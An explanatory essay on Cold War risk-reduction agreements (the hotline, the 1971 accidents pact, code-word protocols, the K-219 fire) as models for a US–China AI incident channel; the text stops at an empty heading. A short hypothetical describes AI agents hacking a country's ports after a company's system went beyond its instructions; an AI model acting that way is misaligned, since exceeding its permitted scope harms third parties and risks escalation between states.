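# Cold War risk-reduction agreements as models for communicating about AI incidents

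## What were the four agreements for, and why apply them to AI?

Between 1963 and 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union made four agreements meant to keep an accident or a misunderstood event from starting a war. The first, in 1963, set up the hotline, a direct line between the two leaders. In 1971 each government promised to tell the other about nuclear accidents, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. In 1987 they agreed to open an office in each capital where staff would exchange written notices. The agreements dealt with what each side knew about the other's actions and how soon it found out, and did not eliminate any weapons.

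Artificial intelligence has given people a reason to revisit the four agreements. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026) looks to the Cold War for guidance on that channel in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, published in the security journal War on the Rocks.

### How messages travelled in October 1962

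In October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and ordered a naval blockade, which his administration called a quarantine, to stop ships from bringing weapons to the island. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had no direct line, so they exchanged letters through their embassies.

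At 4:43 p.m. on Friday 26 October, 9:43 a.m. in Washington, a messenger brought one such letter to the American embassy in Moscow. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev (1962), offered to send no more arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade, and wrote that Soviet military specialists would then have no need to stay there. Embassy staff translated the letter and put it into a telegram marked 7 p.m. Moscow time, noon in Washington. According to the State Department's document collection *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, the first section of the telegram arrived at 6 p.m. and the last at 9. The White House received it at 9:15, eleven and a half hours after the letter reached the embassy. If the time on the telegram is when the staff finished translating, translation took a little over two hours and transmission about nine.

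Meanwhile, Kennedy's crisis committee met at 10 a.m., seventeen minutes after the letter reached the embassy. Kennedy told the committee that the missiles would leave Cuba only if the United States invaded or traded something for them. Later that day he told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he had a couple of hints of a settlement but not enough to go on. He said that unless a political proposal came within 48 hours, he would have to decide what to do about the missile sites. A delay of eleven and a half hours is nearly a quarter of that time.

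Alexander Fomin, the chief Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, had asked John Scali, a television correspondent, over lunch whether the Americans might promise not to invade if the Soviets dismantled the bases. At 7:45 that evening, while the embassy's telegram was still arriving in pieces, Scali met Fomin again and told him, on behalf of the secretary of state, that the government saw real possibilities in the idea. Kennedy's advisers thought the lunch proposal and the letter were one coordinated offer, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, Fomin had acted on his own initiative.

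The next letter travelled much faster, and that caused trouble too. Moscow radio broadcast it at 5 p.m. on Saturday 27 October, the same hour the Russian text reached the embassy. It was 10 a.m. in Washington, and the committee was about to meet. Kennedy read the text out as it came in. Khrushchev now also wanted American missiles out of Turkey, and the committee could not tell whether he meant Turkey alone or every NATO base, or why the terms had changed overnight. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wondered whether hard-liners in Moscow had published their own demands to wreck the private offer. Kennedy thought the stream of proposals might be cover for continued work on the missile sites. According to the meeting record in the State Department's volume, he also objected that he could no longer talk privately to the Turks now that the offer was public. Before the meeting ended,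 the committee learned that the Turkish government had already rejected the exchange in a press statement.

On Sunday Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The Soviets broadcast that message too, because they knew how slow the diplomatic route could be. The CIA's *Message from Moscow* recounts that American monitors, working with British partners, picked up the broadcast and got a translation to the White House before the official version arrived. Kennedy replied at once, without waiting for the official text. He wrote that events had been close to becoming "unmanageable", according to the copy of his reply held by UMBC, a university in Maryland.

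That weekend, the two leaders could choose between a private channel that took half a day and a fast one that the whole world could hear. Steven Miller, in *Nuclear Hotlines*, traces the direct link of 1963 to this experience. The idea had been raised without success as early as 1958. On the Friday of the crisis, with Khrushchev's letter still in transit, a planning paper for Kennedy's committee listed direct communication between the two national command centers among the things worth negotiating. After Cuba, both governments wanted the link. The United States proposed it in December 1962, and the two sides signed an agreement in June 1963.

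### The terms

After the Cuban missile crisis, officials worried most about a war that nobody had chosen. In *inadvertent escalation*, a conflict grows because one side misreads an act or an accident, though neither side wants it to grow. A plan discussed at the Saturday meeting could have caused this. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, wanted the navy ready to board a Soviet tanker, the Graznyy, and to stop her by force if she refused. George Ball, the under secretary of state, then pointed out that the Soviets did not know how far the quarantine zone extended. A Soviet captain could have entered the zone without knowing it and ended up in a fight.

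*Misattribution* means blaming an event on someone who did not cause it or did not intend it. American advisers made a similar but harmless mistake about Fomin's lunch when they credited the Kremlin with an offer that one of its officers had made up. According to Miller's summary, the officials who drafted the American proposal of December 1962 warned of a harmful version, in which one government might mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate move and respond quickly and disproportionately.

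A *confidence-building measure* is a step, usually without enforcement, by which rivals share information or follow agreed conduct so that neither misreads the other. An encyclopedia entry, *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, counts the agreements of 1971 and 1972 as such measures. Lonergan defines them slightly differently, as voluntary and non-binding. That description fits the new AI channel better than the Cold War texts, which the governments signed as agreements and wrote in the language of obligation. Under both the old and new arrangements, nobody can punish a party that stays silent.

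Two kinds of message matter here. In a *notification*, one government tells another, without being asked, that something has happened or is about to happen. When Ball brought up the quarantine zone, Kennedy agreed to ask U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, to tell the Soviets in New York where the line was. This was a notification, though through a third party and several days after the blockade began. In a *clarification*, one government asks another what an event means and gets an answer. Kennedy's committee badly needed one on Saturday morning, when it had two sets of terms from Khrushchev and no quick, private way to ask which set still applied.

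A government can send a notification on its own if it knows what happened and is willing to admit it, but to get clarification it needs someone on the other side who answers, has the facts, and is allowed to share them. An agreement's *trigger* is the condition that makes a notification due.

### The four agreements side by side

| Agreement | Year | Who talks to whom | What triggers a message | Means | Regular meetings |
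|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1963 | Heads of government | No list; either leader decides, in an emergency | Text by teletype; later satellite circuits and facsimile | None |
| Accidents Measures Agreement | 1971 | Governments | Nuclear accidents and unexplained nuclear incidents that could lead to war; certain missile launches | Hotline for urgent messages; otherwise diplomatic channels | No fixed schedule |
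| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 1972 | Navies | Dangerous encounters between ships or aircraft; planned actions that endanger others at sea, such as missile launches | Signals between ships, radio warnings, naval attachés | Yearly |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 1987 | Dedicated offices in the two capitals | Missile launches covered by the 1971 and 1972 agreements; anything else a side chooses to send | Facsimile over two satellite circuits | At least yearly |

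The agreements differ most in the triggers column. American negotiators deliberately set no list of triggers for the hotline. In a working paper quoted in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, they argued that it was neither necessary nor desirable to name in advance every situation in which a leader might use the link. They wanted to keep it for military crises that moved too fast for normal consultation. This left leaders free to write about anything or not to write at all. In 1971 the two governments instead named events that require a government to contact the other.

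The agreement of 1987 combined the two. Max Friedersdorf (1988) sent its text to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, in *Letter Dated 8 March 1988*. The agreement's first protocol requires notice of ballistic missile launches, and a separate article lets either side add other messages "at its own discretion", as a display of good will. According to the preamble, the purpose is to reduce the risk of nuclear war, in particular war through misinterpretation, miscalculation or accident, which is close to the language the Americans had used in 1962.

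The agreements also work at different levels of government. A president and a general secretary will not write to each other about a minor collision between two destroyers, and a naval attaché cannot explain why a city has lost power. Choosing the right level for AI is an open design problem, because an incident might start as a technical fault in one company's computers and look like a deliberate act by a state within hours.

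### Why people compare AI incidents with nuclear accidents

An *unexplained AI incident* is harmful or alarming behaviour by an AI system when nobody yet knows what caused it or who, if anyone, is behind the system. Suppose software agents break into the computers that run a country's ports, and investigators trace them to servers in a rival state. The agents may have come from the rival's military, a criminal group, or a company whose system went beyond its instructions. The injured government sees the damage and suspects its rival, and it may have to decide how to respond before anyone can establish the cause. A government that detected a nuclear explosion or an unannounced missile would be in the same position.

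For the government on the other side of the incident, the difficulty is knowing what to say. In his letter of 27 October 1962, Khrushchev assured Kennedy that Soviet officers controlled the missiles in Cuba and that accidental use was therefore ruled out. Whatever that assurance was worth, it rested on a chain of command. A government whose country is home to a misbehaving AI system may have to write that the system is theirs, that no official ordered what it did, and that they do not yet know why it did it. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre make a similar point about military systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. They argue that an autonomous system can follow its programming without malfunctioning and still act as no commander would have wished, and that the people who deploy it may not understand it well enough to foresee this.

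### What would count as success

People who praise or dismiss these agreements often mean different things by "worked". Four tests separate the claims:

1. *Used at all.* Did a government send a message when the occasion arose?
2. *Used in time.* Did the message arrive before the other side had to decide?
3. *Believed.* Did the people who received it think it was true?
4. *Changed a decision.* Did they then do something other than what they would have done without it?

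Khrushchev's Friday letter is a fair test case, though it went by the old route. It arrived in time, but only just. Kennedy and his advisers took it seriously, partly because of Fomin's false corroboration, and the second letter then gave them reason to doubt it. The Friday letter also seems to have changed what they did. In the Saturday meeting, Bundy proposed telling Khrushchev that the public terms were impossible while the private ones were under study, and Kennedy's own letter that evening took up the private offer. A channel can pass the early tests and still fail the later ones, and a false message sent in a minute is worse than no message.

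For the agreements themselves, the evidence on the last two tests is poor, largely because of secrecy. In *National Security Decision Directive Number 186* (1985), President Ronald Reagan's administration barred anyone from releasing the content of a hotline message without the president's explicit approval. Only the president could disclose even that someone had used the line. The 1987 agreement makes messages between the two centers confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. Some hotline messages have since become public, but Miller describes the public information as uneven. A count of known uses is therefore a minimum, and a lack of public records may only mean that the files are closed.

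The other obstacle would remain even if every file were open, because nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline and compare the results. The Cuban crisis ended without war and without a hotline, so a peaceful outcome after a hotline message is weak evidence that the hotline helped. Successful notices are also hard to study, since one that arrives early enough to prevent an alarm leaves historians almost no evidence. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) concede that the centers' contribution is hard to measure but argue that they have proved their worth. Rose Gottemoeller negotiated arms control treaties for the United States, so her judgement is informed but also an insider's. The Atomic Archive's history, which likewise concludes that the hotline proved its worth, comes from the State Department, part of a government that signed the agreement.

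Routine activity is easier to document but shows less. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that staff at the risk reduction centers test their line every two hours. This is good evidence that a message would get through, but not that anyone would believe it. The best material for the harder tests is dated minutes and letters, like those that survive from October 1962, which record what leaders intended before a message came and what they did after reading it.

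## Did the Moscow–Washington hotline help in crises?

The hotline opened on 30 August 1963, but nobody sent a crisis message over it until 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The State Department has since published that week's messages, along with many of the times they were sent and received, so the week offers the best evidence of what the line could do. The hotline was useful when one side had to explain a military movement, but it worked poorly for negotiating. Leaders also used it, then and later, to threaten and scold each other.

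### From terminal to leader

The 1963 agreement provided for two permanent circuits. A telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and a radio link through Tangier would take over if the cable failed. According to Atomic Archive's history, each government also had to keep its own end working at all times and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

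The hotline was originally conceived as a telephone line. According to Simon and Simon (2017) in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, the planners preferred text because leaders on the telephone might decide in haste, lose their tempers or be misled by a bad translation. A written message gave them time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side translated it.

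Dead Presidents Daily (2007), a history blog, quotes a Kennedy-era description of the route. Operators in the Pentagon typed the president's message on a teleprinter and punched it into a paper tape. They checked the typed copy against the original and fed the tape into a transmitter. A scrambling device encoded the text so that nobody at the relay stations along the 10,000-mile circuit could read it, and a machine in Moscow decoded it and printed it near the premier's office. The encryption relied on tapes of random characters that operators used only once. Each government prepared tapes and delivered them through its embassy, so the two could share a secure line without revealing their own ciphers.

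Operators sent each other test texts every hour to catch faults before anyone needed the line. According to *Hot Line*, a page on the website The Liberty Incident, the only messages between the governments before June 1967 were New Year greetings. The tests did not cover the last stretch, from the terminal to the president. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had the line extended to the White House after learning, in his seventh year in office, that the American terminal was in the Pentagon.

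The two governments have updated the equipment several times. In September 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, which were less vulnerable than the cables, and more terminals in each country. On the same day they signed the Accidents Measures Agreement, which names the hotline as the route for urgent notices. The satellite link began operating in January 1978. In July 1984 they agreed to add fax, which let them send images as well as text, and by 1986 it had replaced the teletype. In January 2008 they added a computer network that carries email. Miller cites a Harvard group's 1983 warning that the line might not survive any but the most limited nuclear exchange, and a similar conclusion by the strategist Desmond Ball in 1991.

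### Twenty messages in six days

In 1967 the Soviet Union was arming Egypt and Syria, and the United States was backing Israel. A crisis began in mid-May, when Egypt moved troops into the Sinai Peninsula, and worsened when it closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. On 28 May President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to propose that they act in parallel. He sent the letter through ordinary diplomatic channels and received no answer. Neither leader used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, when a message might have done the most good.

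Kosygin sent the first message at 7:47 a.m. Washington time on 5 June, a few hours after the fighting began. It arrived at 7:59, and the *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian calls it the first substantive message in the line's history. Kosygin wanted the fighting to stop and asked Johnson to use his influence on Israel. Johnson, who had already been awake for nearly four hours, answered within about an hour (Johnson Library notes to Kosygin, 1967, *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*).

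The American reply opened by addressing the Soviet premier as "Comrade Kosygin". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in Washington that week and helped to handle the messages. According to his recollections in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he believed that the American operators had asked the operators in Moscow how to address the premier and had copied the answer. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, who was at the Moscow end, later told Thompson that the Soviets had wondered whether the president was making fun of them. The greeting did no harm, but putting messages in writing had not removed the risk of giving offence.

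Twenty messages crossed the hotline during the week of the Six-Day War in June 1967. Kosygin sent nine, Johnson sent ten, and one repeated a telegram from Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, to his Soviet counterpart. None ran to more than 500 words. Time stamps in the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, and in related State Department documents show when fourteen of the twenty were sent and received. Eleven of those arrived in under ten minutes, and the slowest took 27. On 10 June, Johnson received a message in English 17 minutes after it left Moscow. In October 1962, Khrushchev's letter had taken eleven and a half hours to make the same journey.

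The fast link between leaders did not help their diplomats negotiate. On 6 June Johnson asked Kosygin to support a United Nations resolution calling for both a ceasefire and a withdrawal of troops. The message reached Moscow at 10:43 a.m. Washington time, and Kosygin did not send his next message until more than seven hours later. By then the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, had agreed to a ceasefire with no mention of withdrawal, which was worse for the Soviet Union's allies. Thompson recalled that Johnson's advisers were elated and surprised, because they would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal. Simon and Simon blame much of the trouble on slow communication between Moscow and its mission in New York. At one point a deputy foreign minister called New York on an open telephone line to say new instructions were coming. Simon and Simon conclude that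 the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation, and that leaders gain little from a fast link if their diplomats cannot keep up.

Another paragraph of the same 6 June message was more useful. The Egyptian government had claimed that American carrier aircraft joined the attack on Egypt, and crowds were attacking American missions in Arab cities. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson said the claim was invented and asked Kosygin to correct the Egyptians, "since you know where our carriers are". Kosygin did know, or could find out, because Soviet ships had followed the carriers since 2 June. The American fleet commander reported that these ships could confirm the carriers had stayed at least 200 miles from Egypt, Syria and Israel.

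The Soviet leadership checked with its ships, which had seen no American aircraft take part, and the Soviet press stopped repeating the charge. Kosygin had never believed it himself, so the message affected Soviet press coverage more than his own view. He never told Johnson the result. Johnson raised the matter again the next day, and American diplomats kept rebutting the charge after the Soviets had checked and dropped it.

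### The attack on the *Liberty*

On 8 June 1967, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, and killed 34 of its crew. For a while the Americans did not know who had attacked them, which makes this the closest case in the hotline's published record to an unexplained AI incident. *Memorandum for the Record* (Gettys, 1967) records what the Pentagon's command center knew and when. The rest of the timeline comes from State Department documents reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

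| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:00 a.m. | Israeli forces attack the ship, according to Israel's own report |
| 9:11 | The Pentagon learns by telephone that a torpedo has hit the *Liberty* |
| 9:45 | Planned launch of armed aircraft from two American carriers, about 90 minutes' flight away |
| 10:15 | The State Department telephones the Soviet embassy to say that aircraft are coming only to investigate |
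| 10:40 | The fleet commander orders the aircraft back |
| 10:45 | The Pentagon receives Israel's admission and apology |
| 11:00 | The State Department calls the embassy again and names Israel |
| 11:17 | Johnson's hotline message leaves Washington; it reaches Moscow at 11:24 |
| 12:20 p.m. | Kosygin replies that he has passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser |

For 94 minutes after the first call, Washington did not know who was responsible. During that time, the fleet commander declared the attackers hostile and authorised his pilots to destroy them if necessary to protect the ship. Washington learned that Israel was responsible when Israel notified the American naval attaché in Tel Aviv. Rusk was furious about the attack, but he told the Israeli ambassador that the speed of the notification might in itself have avoided very serious consequences.

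Johnson's message addressed the danger that Soviet commanders would see American warplanes heading for Egypt and conclude that the United States was entering the war. He asked Kosygin to inform the "proper parties" and wrote that investigation was "the sole purpose" of the flight, although the aircraft were armed and their pilots had permission to fight. The message was also out of date when it left, because the fleet commander had recalled the aircraft 37 minutes earlier. Without the recall, they would have been due over the ship at about 11:15, nine minutes before the message reached Moscow.

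The embassy had received the same explanation by ordinary telephone an hour earlier, but Kosygin first learned of the attack from the hotline, according to Simon and Simon. Thompson considered this the right use of the line and said that it made a big impression on the Russians. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow told the president that such exchanges were one reason the link existed. Kosygin evidently took the message seriously, since he forwarded it to Cairo within the hour. It is harder to say whether the message prevented anything, because no published document shows that Soviet commanders had noticed the aircraft or planned to respond.

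### The threat of 10 June

By the morning of 10 June, Israel had accepted a ceasefire with Syria but was still advancing. At 8:48 Kosygin wrote that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take its own decision. He warned of a clash with the United States that could lead to "a grave catastrophe", and said the necessary actions would include military ones. Each side wrote in its own language, so Thompson was able to check the Russian text to make sure the word "military" was there.

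Johnson's advisers wondered whether the Soviets were testing him, and whether a polite reply would look like retreat. At 9:39 Johnson sent a calm reply explaining that Rusk had pressed Israel the night before, that Israel had promised at 3 a.m. to observe the ceasefire, and that the Israelis now believed the firing had stopped. Five minutes later Kosygin replied that he was in constant contact with Damascus, and that Israel was attacking towards the city with aircraft, artillery and tanks.

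The two leaders could now reach each other in minutes, but they had different information. The United States had no embassy in Damascus, so Richard Helms, the CIA director, tried to get news through friendly governments that still had diplomats there. Johnson's advisers suspected that the Soviet account was right. At 10 a.m. the under secretary of state warned the Israeli ambassador that Washington had passed Israel's assurance on to the Russians, and that American credibility would suffer if that assurance was false.

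Johnson also used the Sixth Fleet to send Moscow a message. According to Helms's account of the meeting, which Saunders recorded in *Memorandum for the Record*, McNamara suggested turning the fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow at once. Johnson agreed to the turn, which let him convey a threat without putting it on the hotline. Simon and Simon, in a later article discussed below, cite historians who believe the order went out too late to affect the Soviet position.

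The two leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours. The tension eased when televised proceedings at the United Nations showed that Israel had accepted the ceasefire arrangements. By then, as Miller notes, Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Kosygin's threat probably added to the pressure on Israel, but Rusk had been pressing Israel since the night before. The threat also led the United States to send warships towards the war, so a message that arrived in time and was believed still made the crisis more dangerous.

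### 1971, 1973 and 1979

The hotline was next known to be used in a crisis in December 1971, when India, with Soviet support, went to war with Pakistan, which the United States favoured. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, recalled in his memoirs that he and an aide drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure". Miller remarks that this is not what the line's creators had in mind.

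In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, count thirty messages that month between President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Only eight went by hotline, because ordinary diplomatic channels had become faster. Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October, after Israel broke a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had negotiated. He accused Israel of treachery and hinted that Nixon knew more about it than Brezhnev did. Nixon replied that he had demanded an immediate end to the fighting, and he accepted a second United Nations resolution. This seems to have satisfied Brezhnev for about a day.

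Brezhnev did not use the hotline for the most dangerous message of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. On 24 October, with an Egyptian army surrounded, he proposed that the two countries send a joint force and wrote that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. The United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. Simon and Simon argue that Brezhnev had expected Nixon to read the proposal as a plea from a partner. If they are right, the message needed clarifying, and neither leader used the hotline to do it. Brezhnev waited eight hours for a written reply. He did not use the hotline again until the evening of 26 October, when he expressed surprise at the alert. In his last message, the following morning, Nixon reported that Israel had let supplies through to the trapped army and that the fighting was almost over.

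The study nevertheless treats the line as valuable in 1973, for a reason other than speed. It argues that leaders who write to each other over the hotline agree to behave as if they trusted each other for the length of a crisis. It cites Kosygin, who threatened and accused Johnson by letter in May 1967 and took a more cooperative tone once he moved to the hotline on 5 June. Yet he issued his gravest threat over the same line five days later. The study also acknowledges that it covers only crises that ended well and often had to rely on Western sources to judge Soviet behaviour. Its theory explains why leaders kept using a line that was no longer the fastest, but the evidence that using it made them more trusting is thin.

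Jimmy Carter used the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 to send what he called the toughest message of his presidency. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan for nine years.

### What leaders used it for

Some of the known messages explained an event, some bargained over terms, and some threatened or rebuked the other side. The table shows how each exchange did on the tests of timing, belief and effect.

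| Exchange | Purpose | In time? | Believed? | Changed a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American carriers, 6 June 1967 | Clarification | After attacks on American missions had begun | Yes; Soviet ships could check it | Soviet press dropped the charge |
| Ceasefire terms, 6 June 1967 | Bargaining | No; diplomats settled first | Not in doubt | Little sign of it |
| USS *Liberty*, 8 June 1967 | Clarification | Barely, and only because the aircraft had turned back | Apparently | Kosygin informed Egypt; no other effect known |
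| Syria, 10 June 1967 | Threat, then clarification | Yes | The threat, yes; Johnson's account of the ceasefire, not at first | American fleet turned east; more pressure on Israel |
| India and Pakistan, 1971 | Threat or rebuke | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Broken ceasefire, 23 October 1973 | Rebuke, then bargaining | Yes | For about a day | Nixon accepted a second resolution |
| Aftermath of the alert, 26–27 October 1973 | Rebuke, then bargaining | After the worst danger | Partly | Unclear |
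| Afghanistan, 1979 | Rebuke | No; the invasion had begun | Unknown | No; Soviet troops stayed |

After an accident, the other side needs a message of clarification, but only a minority of the hotline messages were of this kind. Only three of the twenty messages of June 1967 dealt with the *Liberty*. Johnson's first message about the ship was strictly a notification, since nobody in Moscow had asked, but it also served as a clarification because he explained what the aircraft were for. The available record may understate the share of clarifications. Simon and Simon count eleven known occasions on which one side used the hotline during the Cold War, and only the 1967 correspondence is easy for scholars to read. The accounts of 1971 and 1979 come from Kissinger and Carter, and politicians have more reason to recall a tough message than a routine explanation.

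The clarifications that worked were ones the recipient could check. Kosygin could compare Johnson's denial about the carriers with reports from his own ships. When Johnson passed on Israel's assurance about the ceasefire on 10 June, Kosygin compared it with reports from Damascus and rejected it. The hotline got both messages to him quickly, but it could not make an assurance more reliable than the information it was based on.

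### Insurance or prestige

Miller concedes most of these failings. He writes that a hotline can carry threats or lies as easily as reassurance, and that leaders can ignore it. He still calls it an insurance policy worth having, because it costs little and is ready in advance, and because a normal channel might fail in a crisis, when two governments most need to talk. He also draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies would need a way to communicate to keep a war limited or end one neither had wanted.

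Haraldur Egilsson's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2003) is more skeptical, finding that since 1962 governments have increasingly valued hotlines more for prestige than for their usefulness in a crisis. Britain tried to become a third party to the original agreement. Miller's list of later hotlines partly supports this finding. France got a line to Moscow in 1966 and Britain got one in 1967. In 2015 the United States and India agreed on a line to cement a partnership, although they were in no danger of war with each other.

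Egilsson's finding fits many of these later lines better than the first one. The first line had eleven known uses in the Cold War, too many for it to have been merely symbolic, and the *Liberty* exchange was the kind of event that the planners of 1962 had described. Miller's comparison with insurance also has a weakness, because an insurer must pay for a covered loss, while leaders can leave a hotline unused on the worst day of a crisis, as they did on 24 October 1973.

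Once ordinary channels were as fast as the hotline, its remaining advantage was the prestige of a message sent directly from one leader to the other. That advantage fades if leaders use the line for everything. A few weeks after the 1967 war, Johnson proposed yearly summits, and Kosygin declined, saying Johnson could reach him by hotline whenever he liked. Carter used the hotline in March 1977 to try to move arms talks along. Simon and Simon find Kosygin's casual attitude troubling because it weakens the line's value as a signal of good will in an emergency.

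The hotline stayed in operation after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to Miller, writing in 2020, it had run continuously since 1963 and had added email, chat and video. In November 2024, during Russia's war in Ukraine, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that the two presidents had a secure line that could carry video, but that it was not in use.

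## Did the two sides report nuclear accidents as they promised in 1971?

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement, which, unlike the hotline agreement, obliged them to report certain events to each other. No published record of the best-known accidents and false alarms of the next eighteen years shows either government sending a notice under the agreement's accident articles. Moscow told Washington about a burning nuclear submarine in 1986, but the agreement probably did not require it to.

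### The text, article by article

The agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where the two countries were negotiating limits on their nuclear arsenals. One working group looked for ways to exchange information after a nuclear incident, and another worked on the hotline. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gives this history and the agreement's nine articles.

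Under Article 1, each government undertakes to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Neither side gained a right to inspect the other's safeguards.

Under Article 2, the governments must notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". The government that owns the weapon must also try at once to make it harmless or destroy it.

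Article 3 requires each government to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications. The duty again applies only if there is a risk of nuclear war. Here the government sending the notice may itself feel threatened, and may suspect the government it is notifying.

Article 4 requires each country to give advance notice of planned missile launches that will pass beyond its own territory toward the other. This duty does not depend on the risk of war, so a planner can use a map to decide whether a launch requires notice. The two governments widened the duty in 1988.

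Article 5, which covers other unexplained nuclear incidents, is weaker. Each side promises to act in ways that are harder to misinterpret, and it "may" inform the other side or ask for information when it thinks the danger of war warrants this. The remaining articles make the hotline the main route for urgent messages, provide for consultations when both sides want them, and set no end date for the agreement.

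The phrase "could create a risk" is the main weakness of Articles 2 and 3, because the government that had the accident decides whether it applies. If its experts conclude that a damaged warhead cannot explode, it does not have to notify the other side, even if the other side has seen smoke and is starting to worry. But the risk of war depends partly on what the other side will think, which the government with the damaged warhead may be badly placed to judge. That government also has a reason to play down the risk, since giving notice under Article 2 amounts to admitting that it may have lost control of a nuclear weapon.

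### Six code words

The two governments later tried to speed up the urgent notices. In September 1976 they signed a secret protocol, in force from March 1977, that replaced the first urgent message with a code word and a number. Each government held an agreed full text for each code, so nobody had to draft one in an emergency. The U.S. Department of Defense paper *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) reproduces the protocol and estimates that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval, and that American staff took about ten minutes to translate an official Soviet message.

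| Code | Situation | What the recipient owes |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | Accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation | Information, as it sees fit |
| ATOM 222 | Unidentified objects on missile warning systems | Urgent information |
| ATOM 333 | Interference with warning systems or their communications | Urgent information |
| ATOM 444 | Failed launch of a missile without a nuclear weapon, on a path the other side could misread | Information, as it sees fit |
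| ATOM 555 | Unexplained nuclear incident; the sender wants an explanation | Urgent information |
| ATOM 666 | Unexplained nuclear incident; the sender fears that its own actions look suspicious | Information, as it sees fit |

The protocol fixed one weakness of the 1971 text. Article 5 had let a government ask for an explanation but did not require anyone to answer. Under the protocol, a government that received ATOM 222, 333 or 555 had to make sure that "appropriate" information was sent back urgently, though it could still decide what was appropriate.

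The National Security Archive is a private research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. Its *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) suggests that the protocol may have stayed entirely secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013. If the two governments could keep the code words secret for 36 years, they could also have kept any use of them secret.

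### The fire on K-219

On the morning of 3 October 1986, missile fuel leaked into a launch tube on the Soviet submarine K-219 and exploded. The submarine was on patrol in the Atlantic, northeast of Bermuda, with 16 ballistic missiles aboard. Three of the crew died in the explosion and fire. The control equipment was damaged, so the crew had to shut down the reactors by hand. Sergey Preminin, a young seaman who did part of this work, died in the reactor compartment.

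Accounts differ on when Moscow told Washington about the fire, but the better evidence points to Saturday 4 October. In his *Diary Entry* for that day, Reagan (1986) recorded a call about a submarine on fire and noted that the message came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The Harvard Crimson (1986) also reported that Reagan learned of the fire on Saturday. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986) places Gorbachev's message two hours before the official Soviet news agency, Tass, announced the fire, and Stars and Stripes (1986), the American military newspaper, dates that announcement to Saturday. An introduction to the Soviet records by the National Security Archive (2016) instead dates the notice to 3 October and calls it immediate.

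Tass and the Pentagon both dated the fire to Friday, so Gorbachev's message reached Reagan about a day after the explosion. The *Monitor* mistakenly dated the fire to Saturday, which makes Moscow look quicker than it was. None of these reports gives the hour the message arrived, but *Kremlin Files Shed New Light On Sub Disaster* (2019), from the Bermuda news site Bernews, says Reagan took the call at Camp David while revising that day's radio address.

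The message assured Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination. Tass gave similar assurances, which it attributed to a commission of experts in Moscow. It reported three deaths but did not explain how the fire had started. Reagan sent his regrets for the deaths and offered American help, which the Soviets did not accept. The White House praised Moscow for its speed, and Reagan wrote in his diary, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect."

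American officials could check the message themselves. K-219 was on the surface, and a navy aircraft photographed her damaged missile hatch on Saturday. On Sunday George Shultz, the secretary of state, said on television that American aircraft had found no extra radioactivity in the air, according to an Associated Press report in The Michigan Daily (1986). Moscow's candour is also less remarkable because the submarine was visible. A Western military expert told *Stars and Stripes* that the announcement made him suspect the whole world already knew.

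#### Gorbachev's question

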